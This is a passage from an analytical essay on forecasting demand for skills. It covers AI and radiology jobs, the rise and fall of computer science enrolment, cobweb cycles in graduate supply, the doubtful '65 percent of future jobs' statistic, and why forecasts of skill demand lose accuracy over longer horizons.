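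If software took over all the reading, a hospital could handle the same number of scans with 64 percent of its radiologists. It would still need all of them if the number of scans rose by 56 percent, since 1 / 0.64 is about 1.56. If software only halved the reading time, a rise of 22 percent would be enough. But one reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read. If such radiologists spent 90 percent of their time reading, full automation would leave enough work for one in ten of them, and the number of scans would have to grow tenfold for all of them to be needed.

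The number of scans did rise. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that caseloads grew 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025. Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden* describes a study of 46 million exams that found a rise of about 31 percent since 2018.

Demand for scans can rise when they become cheaper and quicker. Hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, and at Vancouver General the switch nearly doubled radiologists' productivity on CT scans within a year. But Mousa writes that hospitals laid off no radiologists, because doctors ordered more scans. Scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008.

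AI has probably done much less than digital imaging to raise demand so far. In the study of 46 million exams, the number of radiologists rose by nearly 24 percent, while the average number of exams each read per day went from 49.1 to 49.4. If AI had made reading much faster, that average should have risen more, unless the scans also became harder to read. An ageing population and wider health insurance would have increased the demand for scans even without AI.

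Law and payment rules also protect the job. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, requires much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor. Malpractice insurers fear that a single faulty program could harm thousands of patients, and one insurer sells a policy with an "Absolute AI Exclusion".

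Gans compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine and finds it reassuring for other occupations that radiologists are doing well. But radiologists are protected by rules, which is a good reason not to generalise from their case. Programmers, for example, don't have the same protection, because a company can use code written by software without a licensed programmer signing off on it.

### Was Hinton early rather than wrong?

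Hinton's prediction about image reading has turned out better than his advice to stop training radiologists. The first mammogram software, which the FDA approved in 1998, was disappointing. By 2010 clinicians were using it on about three-quarters of American mammograms, but Mousa describes a study of 43 clinics in which the seven that adopted such software did 20 percent more biopsies and found no more cancer.

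Newer software does help radiologists find more cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the same trial showed that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

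Software is also becoming less specialised. Mousa described a patchwork of programs that each look for a single finding in one type of scan. *RADAR*, a model that learned from more than 400,000 abdominal CT examinations and doctors' reports on them, covers 146 findings and can match human experts. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks AI could already replace a great many radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* quotes Katz and disagrees with him, but their dispute is now partly about regulation, which governments can change. Knowable Magazine concludes that Hinton was right to predict a machine colleague as good as radiologists themselves, but may have overlooked how the job market works.

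Hinton largely accepts this. In 2025 he said he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*. He now expects AI and a radiologist together to interpret most medical images. This keeps his prediction that AI will interpret scans, but it no longer supports his advice to stop training radiologists, because hospitals that need radiologists to work with AI must keep training them.

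The timing of the forecast also matters. In 2023 Hinton gave machines another ten or fifteen years to match radiologists, which moves the date to between 2033 and 2038. A doctor who ignored him and started a residency in 2016 would have finished training around 2022, and can expect at least a decade of well-paid work before machines catch up. Hinton's advice was therefore bad for that doctor, even if his forecast turns out to be right but fifteen years early.

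A student who enters medical school in 2026 has a harder choice. They will qualify in about 2036, in the middle of Hinton's revised range. Today's machines are far better than those of 2016, so the failure of his first forecast is only weak evidence against the revised one.

### The boom in computer science

The advice to learn to code came from many sources. The non-profit Code.org began campaigning in 2013 for every school to teach programming, and in 2016 President Obama proposed $4 billion to help states do it. Technology was one of the few industries that looked healthy after the recession of 2007–09, and families wanted degrees that led to well-paid jobs.

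Students responded in large numbers. The number of four-year computer science degrees awarded by American colleges rose about fivefold between 2008 and 2024, more than twice the pace of any other large subject (Ovide and Van Dam, 2026, *The hottest college major hit a wall. What happened?*). Colleges hired staff and put up buildings. At the University of Michigan, the number of computer science majors rose from 748 in 2013 to 2,503 in 2023. A small college in Salt Lake City renamed itself the Neumont College of Computer Science in 2017, then went back to Neumont University in 2025. Both examples come from MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026).

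The advice to learn to code was good for the early cohorts. Someone who enrolled in 2010 graduated in 2014, and over the next five years employment of young graduates in computer occupations grew four times as fast as employment of young graduates generally, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading*. The paper also found that 90 percent of computing graduates aged 22 to 27 had a job in 2023, well above the rate in any year of the decade before the pandemic.

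Later cohorts have done worse. Unemployment among recent computer science graduates was 7.0 percent in 2024, the fifth highest of 73 subjects, compared with 5.6 percent for all recent graduates, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures reported in Ngo (2026), *US's computer science grads face 5th-highest unemployment rate*. Skinner, reporting the same release, puts computer engineering at 7.7 percent or more. These estimates come from small samples, so the exact ranking means little. The Economic Innovation Group calculated that the previous year's 7.5 percent for computer engineers could have been anything from 4 to 11 percent.

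The unemployment rate also excludes people who settle for other work. Damia Sargent, whom MarketWatch interviewed, graduated in computer science from Neumont in 2026 with $96,000 of debt and works as a cashier while looking for a job as a web developer. The New York Fed counts graduates as underemployed if their jobs don't usually need a degree. In early 2026, 41.5 percent of all recent graduates were underemployed, and 5.7 percent of those in the labour force were unemployed.

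The number of students taking computing at four-year colleges began to fall in autumn 2025. It dropped by 8.1 percent, or about 54,000 people, the largest one-year drop in any major subject since at least 2020. (MarketWatch reports a fall of 11 percent, from 232,539 to 206,442, apparently for a narrower set of courses.) The National Student Clearinghouse's *Final Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), which draws on records from nearly all American colleges, shows declines at every level, from 3.6 percent at one group of undergraduate colleges to 14.0 percent among graduate students. The Clearinghouse's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows a further drop of 12.4 percent at four-year colleges the next autumn. Together the two falls would leave enrolment about a fifth below its 2024 level.

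Some of these students stayed in technology. Data science and data analytics had a few hundred students when they became separate subjects in 2020, and more than 35,000 undergraduates by 2025. But that growth took five years, so it can explain only part of a one-year loss of 54,000. Engineering enrolment rose by 7.3 percent in the same autumn. Visa restrictions also contributed to the fall among graduate students by keeping out many of the foreign students who take American master's degrees.

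### Too many graduates or too few jobs?

People usually blame AI for the weak job market for programmers, but pandemic over-hiring and rising interest rates may also have contributed, and colleges were graduating far more programmers than before.

Unemployment among recent computing graduates rose from just under 4 percent in 2022 to just under 6 percent in 2023, which is probably too early for AI to have been the original cause. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and the chatbots of its first year were too limited to replace many programmers. Over-hiring and interest rates fit the timing better.

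Oversupply can't be the whole explanation either. Demand must also have weakened, because young graduates' employment in computer occupations stopped growing for much of 2023 and 2024, after years of rapid growth. If the number of graduates rises and demand stays the same, pay falls or more graduates go without work, but employers have no reason to hire fewer of them.

AI has probably become a bigger cause since then, because it can now do many programming tasks from start to finish. The payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied support this, but companies that hired too many people during the pandemic also tend to stop recruiting juniors first. Nobody has yet worked out how much each cause contributed.

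Students can react to layoffs without knowing the cause. Matthew Holsapple, a research director at the Clearinghouse, said in a WYSU radio report (2026) that students see the same news of layoffs as everyone else. Gavin O'Malley, a student who talked to Ovide and Van Dam, chose mechanical engineering mainly because so many of the best students at his school were applying for computer science.

### The cobweb model

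O'Malley's reasoning was unusual because he considered how many others were making the same choice. In the simplest model of career choice, students look only at current pay. The economist Richard Freeman used such a model in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976) to explain why the job market for engineers swung between shortage and glut. High pay attracts students, who all graduate four years later and push pay down. Low pay then deters the next group, and the resulting shortage pushes pay up again. Economists call this a cobweb cycle because plotting these swings on a supply and demand graph produces a web shape.

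Two equations are enough. Let *W* be starting pay in thousands of dollars and *G* the number of new graduates in thousands:

*W*ₜ = 130 − 0.5 × *G*ₜ

*G*ₜ = 1.6 × *W*ₜ₋₄ − 28

In the first equation, each extra thousand graduates lowers starting pay by $500. In the second, each extra $1,000 of pay attracts 1,600 more students, who graduate four years later. The market balances at 100,000 graduates earning $80,000, because that pay attracts 100,000 students.

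Now suppose a brief boom raises starting pay to $100,000 for one year. Students enrol in response, and 132,000 of them graduate four years later. The boom is over by then, so their starting pay is 130 − 0.5 × 132 = 64, or $64,000. The low pay deters the next group of students, and only about 74,000 graduate in year eight, starting on $93,000.

Each class's pay misses the balance by 0.8 times as much as that of the class four years earlier, in the opposite direction. The 0.8 comes from multiplying the two responses, 0.5 and 1.6. In general, if *b* is the effect of graduates on pay, *d* is the effect of pay on enrolment, and *W*\* is the balancing wage:

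*W*ₜ − *W*\* = −*bd* × (*W*ₜ₋₄ − *W*\*)

The swings die out if *bd* is less than 1, repeat for ever if it equals 1, and grow if it is more than 1. The table keeps the same balance and the same boom, and changes only how strongly students respond to pay:

| Year | Graduates, *bd* = 0.8 | Pay, *bd* = 0.8 | Pay, *bd* = 1 | Pay, *bd* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
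| 4 | 132,000 | $64,000 | $60,000 | $56,000 |
| 8 | 74,000 | $93,000 | $100,000 | $109,000 |
| 12 | 120,000 | $70,000 | $60,000 | $45,000 |
| 16 | 84,000 | $88,000 | $100,000 | $121,000 |

Where employers can easily find substitutes, a shortage barely raises pay, so *b* is small and the cycle fades. The worst swings should therefore occur in specialised occupations with few substitutes, the same ones for which Moura Castro thought forecasts were indispensable.

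Computer science enrolment fits the cobweb model only loosely. It slumped in the late 1980s and again after the dot-com crash, and recovered both times. But for a four-year degree the model predicts peaks eight years apart, and in the latest boom enrolment rose for about fifteen years. Demand for programmers kept growing for most of that time, so each larger class still found work. Employers also hire programmers from other fields, since only about 30 percent of workers in computer occupations studied computing. The model explains the glut at the end of the boom better than it explains the boom itself.

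The cycle is weaker in radiology because hospitals decide how many residents to train. As long as enough students apply to fill those places, a rise or fall in applications doesn't change the number of radiologists.

### Do forecasts calm the cycle or make it worse?

A forecast can stop the cobweb cycle if it gives students a better guide than current pay. In the unstable case, where *bd* is 1.2, suppose half the students ignore the current pay of $100,000 and believe a forecast of $80,000 in the long run. Only the other half respond to the boom, so the multiplier falls to 0.6 and the swings die out quickly.

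But a forecast that students believe also changes how many of them enrol and what they earn. In the first case, with *bd* at 0.8, 132,000 students would enrol during the boom and their pay would drop to $64,000 if no one published a forecast. If a forecaster works this out and publishes the $64,000 figure, and every student believes it, only 74,000 enrol and they end up earning $93,000.

One forecast would avoid this problem. If the forecaster predicts $80,000 and everyone believes it, 100,000 students enrol and earn $80,000. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a forecast that allows for people's reactions can, under fairly general conditions, still come true. But to make such a forecast, the forecaster has to know how many people will believe it and how strongly they will respond, and nobody measures either precisely.

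This also makes a forecast hard to judge afterwards. If a warning of a shortage attracts enough students to prevent one, the warning looks like a mistake. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice, by contrast, the shortage of radiologists would be worse and their pay probably even higher, and the few people who trained anyway would have benefited most.

Forecasts can also amplify the cycle. Suppose pay is $20,000 above its long-run level, but enthusiastic publicity leads students to act as if the gap were $30,000. Their response is then 50% larger, which raises a multiplier of 0.8 to 1.2, and a cycle that would have faded grows instead.

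The campaign to teach coding probably worked in this direction. It urged students towards a subject that high pay was already making popular, and nobody said how many programmers would be enough. How much difference it made is unclear, because good jobs would have attracted many students anyway. Today's warnings that AI has made a computing degree worthless make the opposite mistake, by discouraging students when a weak job market is already putting them off. Aaron Reed, Neumont's chief executive, told MarketWatch that falling enrolment could eventually create a shortage of qualified graduates. Reed has an interest in saying so because he sells computing degrees, but the cobweb model also implies that this could happen.

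Forecasters could help students without predicting demand, by reporting how many people are already studying for a field. Most of the people who will graduate in the next three years have already enrolled, and the Clearinghouse counts them every autumn. A student who saw that number beside the projected number of jobs would at least know how crowded the field was about to become.

Even then, the student would have to decide why pay is low. In the example, graduates in year four earn $64,000, and a student choosing that year can't tell from this figure whether pay will recover. If the low pay is only the bottom of a cycle, it is an excellent time to enrol, because the small class that graduates in year eight will earn $93,000. But if by then AI has lowered what employers will pay by $30,000, whatever the number of graduates, the same class will earn $63,000.

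## How fast does the demand for skills change, and do employers see it coming?

The American mix of jobs changed more slowly between 1990 and 2017 than in any earlier period back to 1880, according to Deming, Ong and Summers (2025) in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*. They sorted the jobs in each census into 20 broad groups and measured "churn" by adding up the changes in each group's share of employment over a decade, regardless of direction.

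Sales jobs, for example, fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of employment between 2012 and 2022, while business jobs rose from 4.4 to 5.8 percent. Together these changes added 3.1 percentage points to churn.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) scores its no-change rule with the same sum, so the rule's error of 11.5 points across major groups for 2014–24 also measures churn. Each move counts twice, so about 6 percent of jobs, half the error, ended up in a different group.

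The most turbulent years were 1940 to 1970. Farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points, and transport's fell from 15 to 8 percent as cars replaced railways. The 2010s, when Frey and Osborne's 47 percent automation-risk estimate was in the news, were among the calmest decades on record. *False Alarmism* (2017), an Information Technology and Innovation Foundation report covering 1850 to 2015, also found occupational change at a historic low. Part of the slowdown is arithmetic, because farming employed more than 40 percent of workers in 1880 but only about 3 percent in 1970, so it had far fewer left to lose.

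The recent calm in the labor market may be over. The number of retail sales workers fell by 850,000 between 2013 and 2023, while the economy added more than 19 million jobs. Science and technology jobs grew from 6.5 percent of employment in 2010 to nearly 10 percent in 2024. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (2024), noted that the latest four years looked more disruptive than any since the 1970s, but that it was too early to separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic. The data end in April 2024, so they don't capture the effects of the much stronger AI systems released since.

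### Most people have a new job title

Measures of occupational churn don't capture new kinds of work within a broad occupational group. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) estimate in *New Frontiers* that about 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in job titles added since 1940. The figure was 74 percent for professionals and 46 percent for production workers.

People describe their jobs to the census in their own words, and clerks match the answers to an index of about 35,000 titles. When clerks keep seeing a job that matches no title, managers decide whether to add it. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index and excluded new titles that only reworded old ones, such as "software applications developer" when "software developer" was already listed.

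The 60 percent is approximate because the Census Bureau doesn't count the workers under each title. If 40 of an occupation's 100 titles are new, Autor and colleagues assume that 40 percent of its workers do new work. That may be too high, since new titles often start out with few workers. But the bureau also leaves many extinct titles in the index, which understates the share of new titles.

A new title doesn't always mean a new skill. "Sommelier" entered the index in 2010 and "mental-health counselor" in 1970, although people had done both jobs for much longer. Orville and Wilbur Wright listed themselves as bicycle merchants in the 1900 census and as aeroplane inventors in the 1910 census. "Airplane designer" did not enter the index until 1950, so a forecaster who relied on it would have noticed the occupation decades late.

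Autor and colleagues partly explained where new work appeared by comparing the text of patents with descriptions of occupations. New job titles tended to follow inventions that improved or extended what an occupation produces, such as solar cells for electricians, but not inventions that took over workers' tasks. Population changes also contributed by raising demand for some personal services. A forecaster might use these patterns to guess which occupations will gain new kinds of work, but Autor and colleagues found them by looking back over eight decades, which is much easier than predicting the next one.

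### New requirements in the same job

Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, measured how demand for skills changed within occupations. They used nearly 23 million online job advertisements from 2007 and 2019, which mentioned about 15,000 skills. They counted a skill as new if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2019 and was either absent in 2007 or at most a twentieth as common then. They counted a skill as obsolete if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2007 and was either absent in 2019 or at most a fifth as common.

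They then compared job advertisements from the same employer, in the same city, for the same occupation. By 2019, 29 percent asked for at least one new skill. The figure was 47 percent in computing and mathematics, and below 20 percent in education, law and social services. About a third of the turnover in skills came from specific software. Python and R spread, while Adobe Flash and QuarkXPress declined.

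These numbers are smaller than they sound. The average advertisement lists nine skills, so if those 29 percent had one new skill each, only about 3 percent of all the requirements would have been new. The true share is higher, because some advertisements listed several new ones. The method may also miss change in licensed professions, because hospitals don't need to advertise for a new technique if medical schools already teach it.

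Deming and Noray describe a career as a race between learning and obsolescence. In their model, a worker leaves school with skills *H*, learns an amount *a* each year, and loses a fraction Δ of the value of those skills each year as new tasks replace old ones. With a pay rate *w*, earnings in year *t* are:

*earnings*ₜ = *w* × (*H* + (*t* − 1) × *a*) × (1 − Δ)^(*t*−1)

Suppose a programmer starts on $72,500 and an administrator on $50,000, a lead of 45 percent. Both begin with 10 units of skill and learn one more each year, but the programmer loses 4 percent a year to obsolescence and the administrator 2 percent. Ten years later the programmer earns about $96,400 and the administrator $81,700, so the programmer's lead has shrunk to 18 percent.

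Census survey data for 2009–17 show a similar but weaker pattern for degrees. Graduates in computer science and engineering earned about 45 percent more than the comparison group early in their careers and 33 percent more at age 50. For business graduates, the lead fell from 38 to 20 percent. In an earlier version of the paper, *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work* (2018), Deming and Noray reported that the return to applied technical degrees fell by more than half in the first decade of work.

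The lead shrinks more because of the jobs than the degrees. Among graduates of other subjects who worked in computing or engineering, it dropped from about 40 percent to 20 percent within ten years. The lead grew for computing and engineering graduates who worked in other fields. A student who learned to code and later moved into management could have done well even if their programming skills went out of date. These figures mostly compare people of different ages in the same years, so differences between generations may explain some of the gap.

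### What stayed in demand

Reading, writing and arithmetic have been useful throughout, and demand for them has probably grown. Professional occupations, most of which now require a degree, rose from less than 10 percent of American jobs in 1880 to about 45 percent in 2024. Job advertisements are a poor measure of demand for these basic skills, because employers rarely list the ones they take for granted, such as reading in an advertisement for a lawyer. The skills themselves have also changed. Bookkeepers once had to add long columns of figures correctly, but now they have to notice when a spreadsheet's total looks wrong.

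Someone in 1940 could have predicted that literacy would stay useful by assuming that skills used in almost every job will remain in demand. This is an unusually safe forecast because it doesn't depend on which occupations grow. Accountants and nurses both need to read, for example, so a forecaster who expected growth in accounting and saw it in nursing instead would still have been right about literacy.

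Looking only at skills that lasted, though, can make this seem more predictable than it was. A list of safe office skills from 1940 might well have included shorthand and neat handwriting. A correct forecast that literacy will matter also does little to help an 18-year-old who can already read and has to choose a course.

Demand for social skills is harder to anticipate. Deming and colleagues recount Deming's surprising 2017 finding that science and technology jobs shrank as a share of American employment between 2000 and 2012, while other professional jobs grew quickly. Deming's explanation was that complex work requires people to deal with one another, which the technology of the time could not easily automate. Management, education and health care, which rely heavily on social skills, have kept growing since.

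Some people anticipated this. In 1960, Simon expected a move into face-to-face work, and Levy and Murnane later listed complex communication among the tasks computers would not take over. But anyone who avoided technical work because of the 2000–12 figures would have missed the boom that followed. Deming's explanation also depends on what machines can do, and they can now hold a convincing conversation in text. Past demand for social skills is therefore better evidence of future demand for them in face-to-face work than in answering customers' emails.

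### Where the 65 percent came from

In 2016 the World Economic Forum repeated a "popular estimate" that 65 percent of children entering primary school would end up in types of job that did not yet exist. It cited *Shift Happens*, a series of online videos from 2007. The videos don't appear to make that claim, as Chalkbeat's *To back up claim that schools must change, DeVos cites made-up statistic* (2017) points out.

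They claimed instead that the ten jobs most in demand in 2010 had not existed in 2004. In *A Field Guide to "Jobs that Don't Exist Yet"*, Doxtdator (2017) traced this claim to an audience member's notes on a 2006 speech by Richard Riley, a former US education secretary.

Cathy Davidson's 2011 book *Now You See It* popularized the 65 percent figure. In *65% of Future Jobs Haven't Been Invented Yet* (2017), Davidson recalls finding it in a 2007 book by the futurist Jim Carroll and following his citation to an Australian website. The site later disappeared, and she could not reach the people behind the study. The footnote in *Now You See It* cites a US Department of Labor report that does not contain the number, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives. Davidson stopped using the figure in about 2012.

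By then others were citing one another for the figure. A post on MSPnet, a website for mathematics and science educators, traced it back from an IBM report to *Fortune* magazine, then to the Forum, and finally to the videos. The Forum's website still uses the figure to introduce a video, *This tech expert argues that we're teaching our kids useless knowledge*.

The general idea is much older. Doxtdator found that Devereux Josephs, an insurance executive who chaired President Eisenhower's committee on higher education, told a conference in 1957 that young people would "fill many jobs that do not now exist". He was right, but he gave no number or date that anyone could check.

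According to the EdCan Network's *Building on Illusions*, two British teachers, Daisy Christodoulou and Andrew Old, investigated the 65 percent claim for a BBC radio programme in 2017. Davidson reports that the BBC's researchers compared past and present job titles and found that perhaps a third were new, even on a generous count.

Autor and colleagues' estimate gives a similar answer. If 60 percent of employment moved into new titles over 78 years at a steady rate, the share in new titles after *t* years is:

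*new share* = 1 − 0.4^(*t*/78)

For a child who starts school at five, that comes to 18 percent of jobs by age 22, 34 percent by 40 and 51 percent by 66. Reaching 65 percent would take 89 years. More than half of the children might still hold a new kind of job at some point, because people change jobs and new kinds of jobs could start to appear faster. But nobody has produced evidence for the 65 percent figure.

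### Do skills have a half-life?

Another popular claim is that skills have a "half-life" of a few years, often five. The term comes from physics, where it means the time half of a radioactive substance takes to decay. In 1960 Burton and Kebler applied it to scientific literature, to mean the most recent period in which half of the publications still in use had appeared. A 1982 study by McDowell, cited by Deming and Noray, found that citations to academic work fall off faster in physics and chemistry than in history and English. But scientists can stop citing a paper because everyone has learned what was in it, so a fall in citations doesn't show that the knowledge has become useless.

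The advertisements allow a direct test. If demand for a skill halves every five years, the share left after twelve years is:

2^(−12/5) = 19 percent

That is just below one-fifth, the level at which Deming and Noray call a skill obsolete. If skills had a five-year half-life, almost every advertisement from 2007 would therefore have listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019. Even in computing, only about 16 percent of advertisements did.

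The test can miss changes in a skill's content when its name stays the same. Someone who learned Python in 2007 and never used it again would struggle with a Python job in 2019. Some products do become obsolete quickly, but their users may not suffer much. Deming and Noray mention a 2019 study by Horton and Tambe, which found that demand for Adobe Flash collapsed soon after Apple announced that it would stop supporting it, but programmers' pay held up because they learned other tools.

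### What employers expect

Since 2016 the World Economic Forum has regularly asked large employers how much they expect skills to change. The first survey covered 371 employers with more than 13 million workers in nine industries and 15 economies, according to its summary, *The Future of Jobs and Skills*. People Matters' *The future of jobs* reports that the heads of personnel and strategy who responded expected more than a third of core skills in 2020 to be ones that employers did not yet consider crucial.

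In 2023 employers expected 44 percent of workers' core skills to change, and in 2025 they expected 39 percent to change by 2030, according to Outlook Business' *Is AI The Skill of Future*. The latest survey, *The Future of Jobs Report 2025*, covered more than 1,000 employers with over 14 million workers in 55 economies.

The Forum revised the survey after its first edition, and the mix of employers changes with each edition. The average company surveyed had about 35,000 workers in 2016 and about 14,000 in 2025. A difference of a few points between editions could therefore come from who answered rather than from how fast demand for skills is changing.

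Nobody appears to have checked whether the expected changes in skills happened. To check, the Forum would have had to record which skills each company called core in 2016 and ask the same companies again in 2020. The pandemic would have complicated the results, but they would still have been informative.

The job advertisements suggest that employers expected too much change. If a third of the nine skills in a typical advertisement were new, and the new ones were spread at random, about 97 percent of advertisements would contain at least one. Deming and Noray found that 29 percent did, even though their comparison covered twelve years rather than four. The comparison with employers' expectations is rough because their method would not count an existing skill as new when an employer began to treat it as crucial. Still, it would take many such cases to explain the difference.

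The Forum's forecasts for jobs also look high. In 2025 it expected 170 million jobs to be created and 92 million to be lost by 2030, together equal to 22 percent of current jobs, according to Eco-Business' *Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025). Churn across detailed American occupations was 21.1 points between 2014 and 2024, so the Forum was forecasting about as much change in five years as the United States had seen in ten. But the Forum's figure covers many poorer countries, where work may change faster, and includes overall job growth, which churn leaves out.

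Employers may be no better at judging the overall pace of change. The Forum's *Future of Jobs 2018* (2018) said that change had "only accelerated further" since 2016, at the end of the calmest period in the American record. Employers could have meant change within jobs, which churn doesn't measure. They also have some reason to stress how quickly skills go out of date, because they gain if schools and governments pay for training that companies would otherwise provide.

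### Forecasting from job advertisements

Several teams have trained software to extend the trends in job advertisements. Garcia de Macedo, Baldwin and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Skills Demand Forecasting via Representation Learning of Temporal Dynamics*, used American advertisements from 2010 to 2019. For each skill in each occupation they calculated:

*skill share* = (*advertisements naming the skill* / *all advertisements for the occupation*) × *the occupation's share of employment*

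If 40 percent of advertisements for data analysts mention Python, and data analysts are 0.5 percent of all workers, then Python's skill share in that occupation is 0.2 percent. The team trained neural networks on the monthly figures and tested them on the final months. In the results for one of the designs, 0 is a perfect forecast:

| Months ahead | Average error, 11 groups of skills | Business management | Machine learning |
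|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 24 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| 36 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 1.74 |

The average forecast error was four times as large three years out as it was six months out. Errors were largest for machine learning, the kind of fast-moving skill a college would most want forecast. For broad career areas such as health care and finance, the forecasts were off by only 2.2 percent at one year and 6.7 percent at three.

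Garcia de Macedo and colleagues compared their networks with older statistical models but not with a naive benchmark, such as a forecast of no change. Demand for a field as broad as health care barely changes in a year, so that forecast might also have been off by about 2 percent. The researchers also tried many settings and gave the best results, without describing any separate data for choosing among them, so the reported errors are probably somewhat too low.

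Yazdanian, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *On the radar*, used simple benchmarks. They used 31,350 job advertisements from Singapore's technology sector to try to predict which of 987 skills would "emerge" in 2019. In their main test, a skill emerged if its growth was in the top 35 percent and it had not been among the most popular 20 percent the year before. By that definition, 166 skills emerged.

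Their simplest serious rival to the model was a rule that picks the most popular skills just below the popularity limit. They scored both with a measure called F1, which rewards finding the skills that emerge and penalises false alarms:

*F1* = 2 × *correct picks* / (*all picks* + *skills that emerged*)

| | Picks | Correct | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 243 | 132 | 111 | 0.645 |
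| Simple rule | 310 | 143 | 167 | 0.600 |

The model was better, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms, but nearly half of its picks were still wrong. A college that opened a course for each pick would have opened 111 courses for skills that did not take off. The model also did worse later in the year, finding 38 of the 47 skills that emerged only in the first half of 2019 but 23 of the 39 that emerged only in the second half. These results come from a single test year in one industry.

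Yazdanian and colleagues originally wanted experts to identify emerging skills. They contacted more than 100, but the roughly 25 who replied disagreed so much that the team instead defined emerging skills from job advertisements alone.

Even a good model of this kind can detect a change in demand only after it shows up in job advertisements. Garcia de Macedo and colleagues note that a government plan to build chip factories would not affect their forecasts until hiring had begun. They consider the forecasts credible for about a year, compared with up to 20 years of schooling and 40 of work, and say their method can reveal little about the lifetime value of basic mathematics or grammar. A year's warning may be enough to plan a short course in a new programming tool, but a student starting a four-year degree will graduate about three years after the forecast ends.

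## Why do forecasts get worse as they reach further ahead?

Forecasts based on job advertisements lost much of their accuracy within three years. Any forecast of skill demand becomes less accurate as it reaches further ahead, for several reasons. Better data and methods could reduce some of these sources of error, but others would remain no matter how much forecasters knew about the present.

### Errors that multiply

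The occupational method multiplies five numbers together, from total output down to the share of workers with a given qualification. Suppose each number is 10 percent off. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel:

*combined error* ≈ √(10² + 10² + 10² + 10² + 10²) = 22 percent

If all five numbers are 10 percent too high, the errors don't cancel, and the forecast is 61 percent too high (1.1⁵ = 1.61). In the earlier example, planners in a small country expected to need 81,000 nurses with degrees. With errors like these, hospitals might want only about 50,000.

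Real errors usually fall between these two cases. If technology improves faster than expected, output would rise but each unit would take fewer workers to produce, so a forecaster who missed the change would make two errors that partly offset each other. But a new kind of treatment could raise health care's share of output, nurses' share of health care workers and the proportion of nurses with degrees at once, and the errors from missing it would compound.

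A longer horizon makes each of the five errors bigger. If the forecaster has the trend right and only the yearly ups and downs are unpredictable, the error grows with the square root of time, so looking four times as far ahead doubles it. If the trend is wrong, the error grows much faster. Overestimating annual growth by one percentage point makes a forecast about 10 percent too high after ten years, 28 percent after 25 and nearly 50 percent after 40.

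*Excess, Shortage, or Sufficient Physician Workforce* (Dodoo, Phillips and colleagues, 2005) compared three projections of the number of American family doctors from 2005 to 2020. The annual growth rates were 3.2, 2.1 and 0.8 percent. After one year, the highest and lowest projections would differ by less than 2.5 percent. Compounded over fifteen years, the same rates imply total growth of 60, 37 and 13 percent.

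The first of these models assumed that hospitals would add training posts as the economy grew, and the second that existing trends and policies would continue. The third calculated how many doctors the population ought to have. Dodoo and colleagues argued that nobody could rely on such projections until people agreed on the health outcomes they wanted. That is true of the third model, which estimates a requirement, but the other two describe what will happen under stated assumptions, and anyone can check them against the number of doctors in 2020.

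Forecasters can reduce the combined error by improving the least accurate number first. If one of the five numbers is 20 percent off and the other four are each 5 percent off, the combined error is again 22 percent. Halving the large error reduces that to 14 percent, while halving all four small ones reduces it only to 21 percent.

Larger government surveys would be a cheap way to improve the data behind some forecasts, though they would not help with unforeseen events. The National Research Council committee that reviewed forecasts of scientists noted that these surveys had shrunk since the late 1970s, which made small fields hard to model. It also cited a 1993 review by Leslie and Oaxaca, who had found faults in virtually every model of the supply and demand for scientists. Modellers had chosen the wrong variables or time lags, they had used poor data, or unforeseen events had upset their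 forecasts, and many models had all of these problems.

### Why a shortage is harder to forecast than a workforce

Suppose forecasters expect employers to want 100 engineers, give or take 10, and expect 95 to be available, give or take 5. The expected shortage is 5. Its margin of error comes from both forecasts:

√(10² + 5²) = 11

The forecast shortage is therefore 5, give or take 11, so there may be no shortage at all. If the margins are standard deviations and the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of a shortage is 67 percent, and a college that opened a course because of this forecast would find a surplus about one time in three.

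Estimating supply more accurately would hardly help. Even if the forecasters knew that exactly 95 engineers would be available, the chance of a shortage would only rise to 69 percent. To be 95 percent sure of a shortage this small, they would need to predict both supply and demand to within about 2 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics missed by an average of 12 percent over eleven years, even for large occupations. At longer horizons, predicting whether there will be a shortage or a surplus becomes close to guessing. If the margins of error for supply and demand both double, the chance of a shortage is 59 percent.

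Errors of this size make no difference when the gap is large, as when a country has 20 engineers and needs 100. This is partly why African governments had an easier forecast to make in the early 1960s. Most of the shortages and surpluses that forecasters have announced in rich countries were much smaller relative to the workforce. The doctor surplus that GMENAC forecast for 1990, for instance, was 13 percent of the expected supply.

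### More time to react

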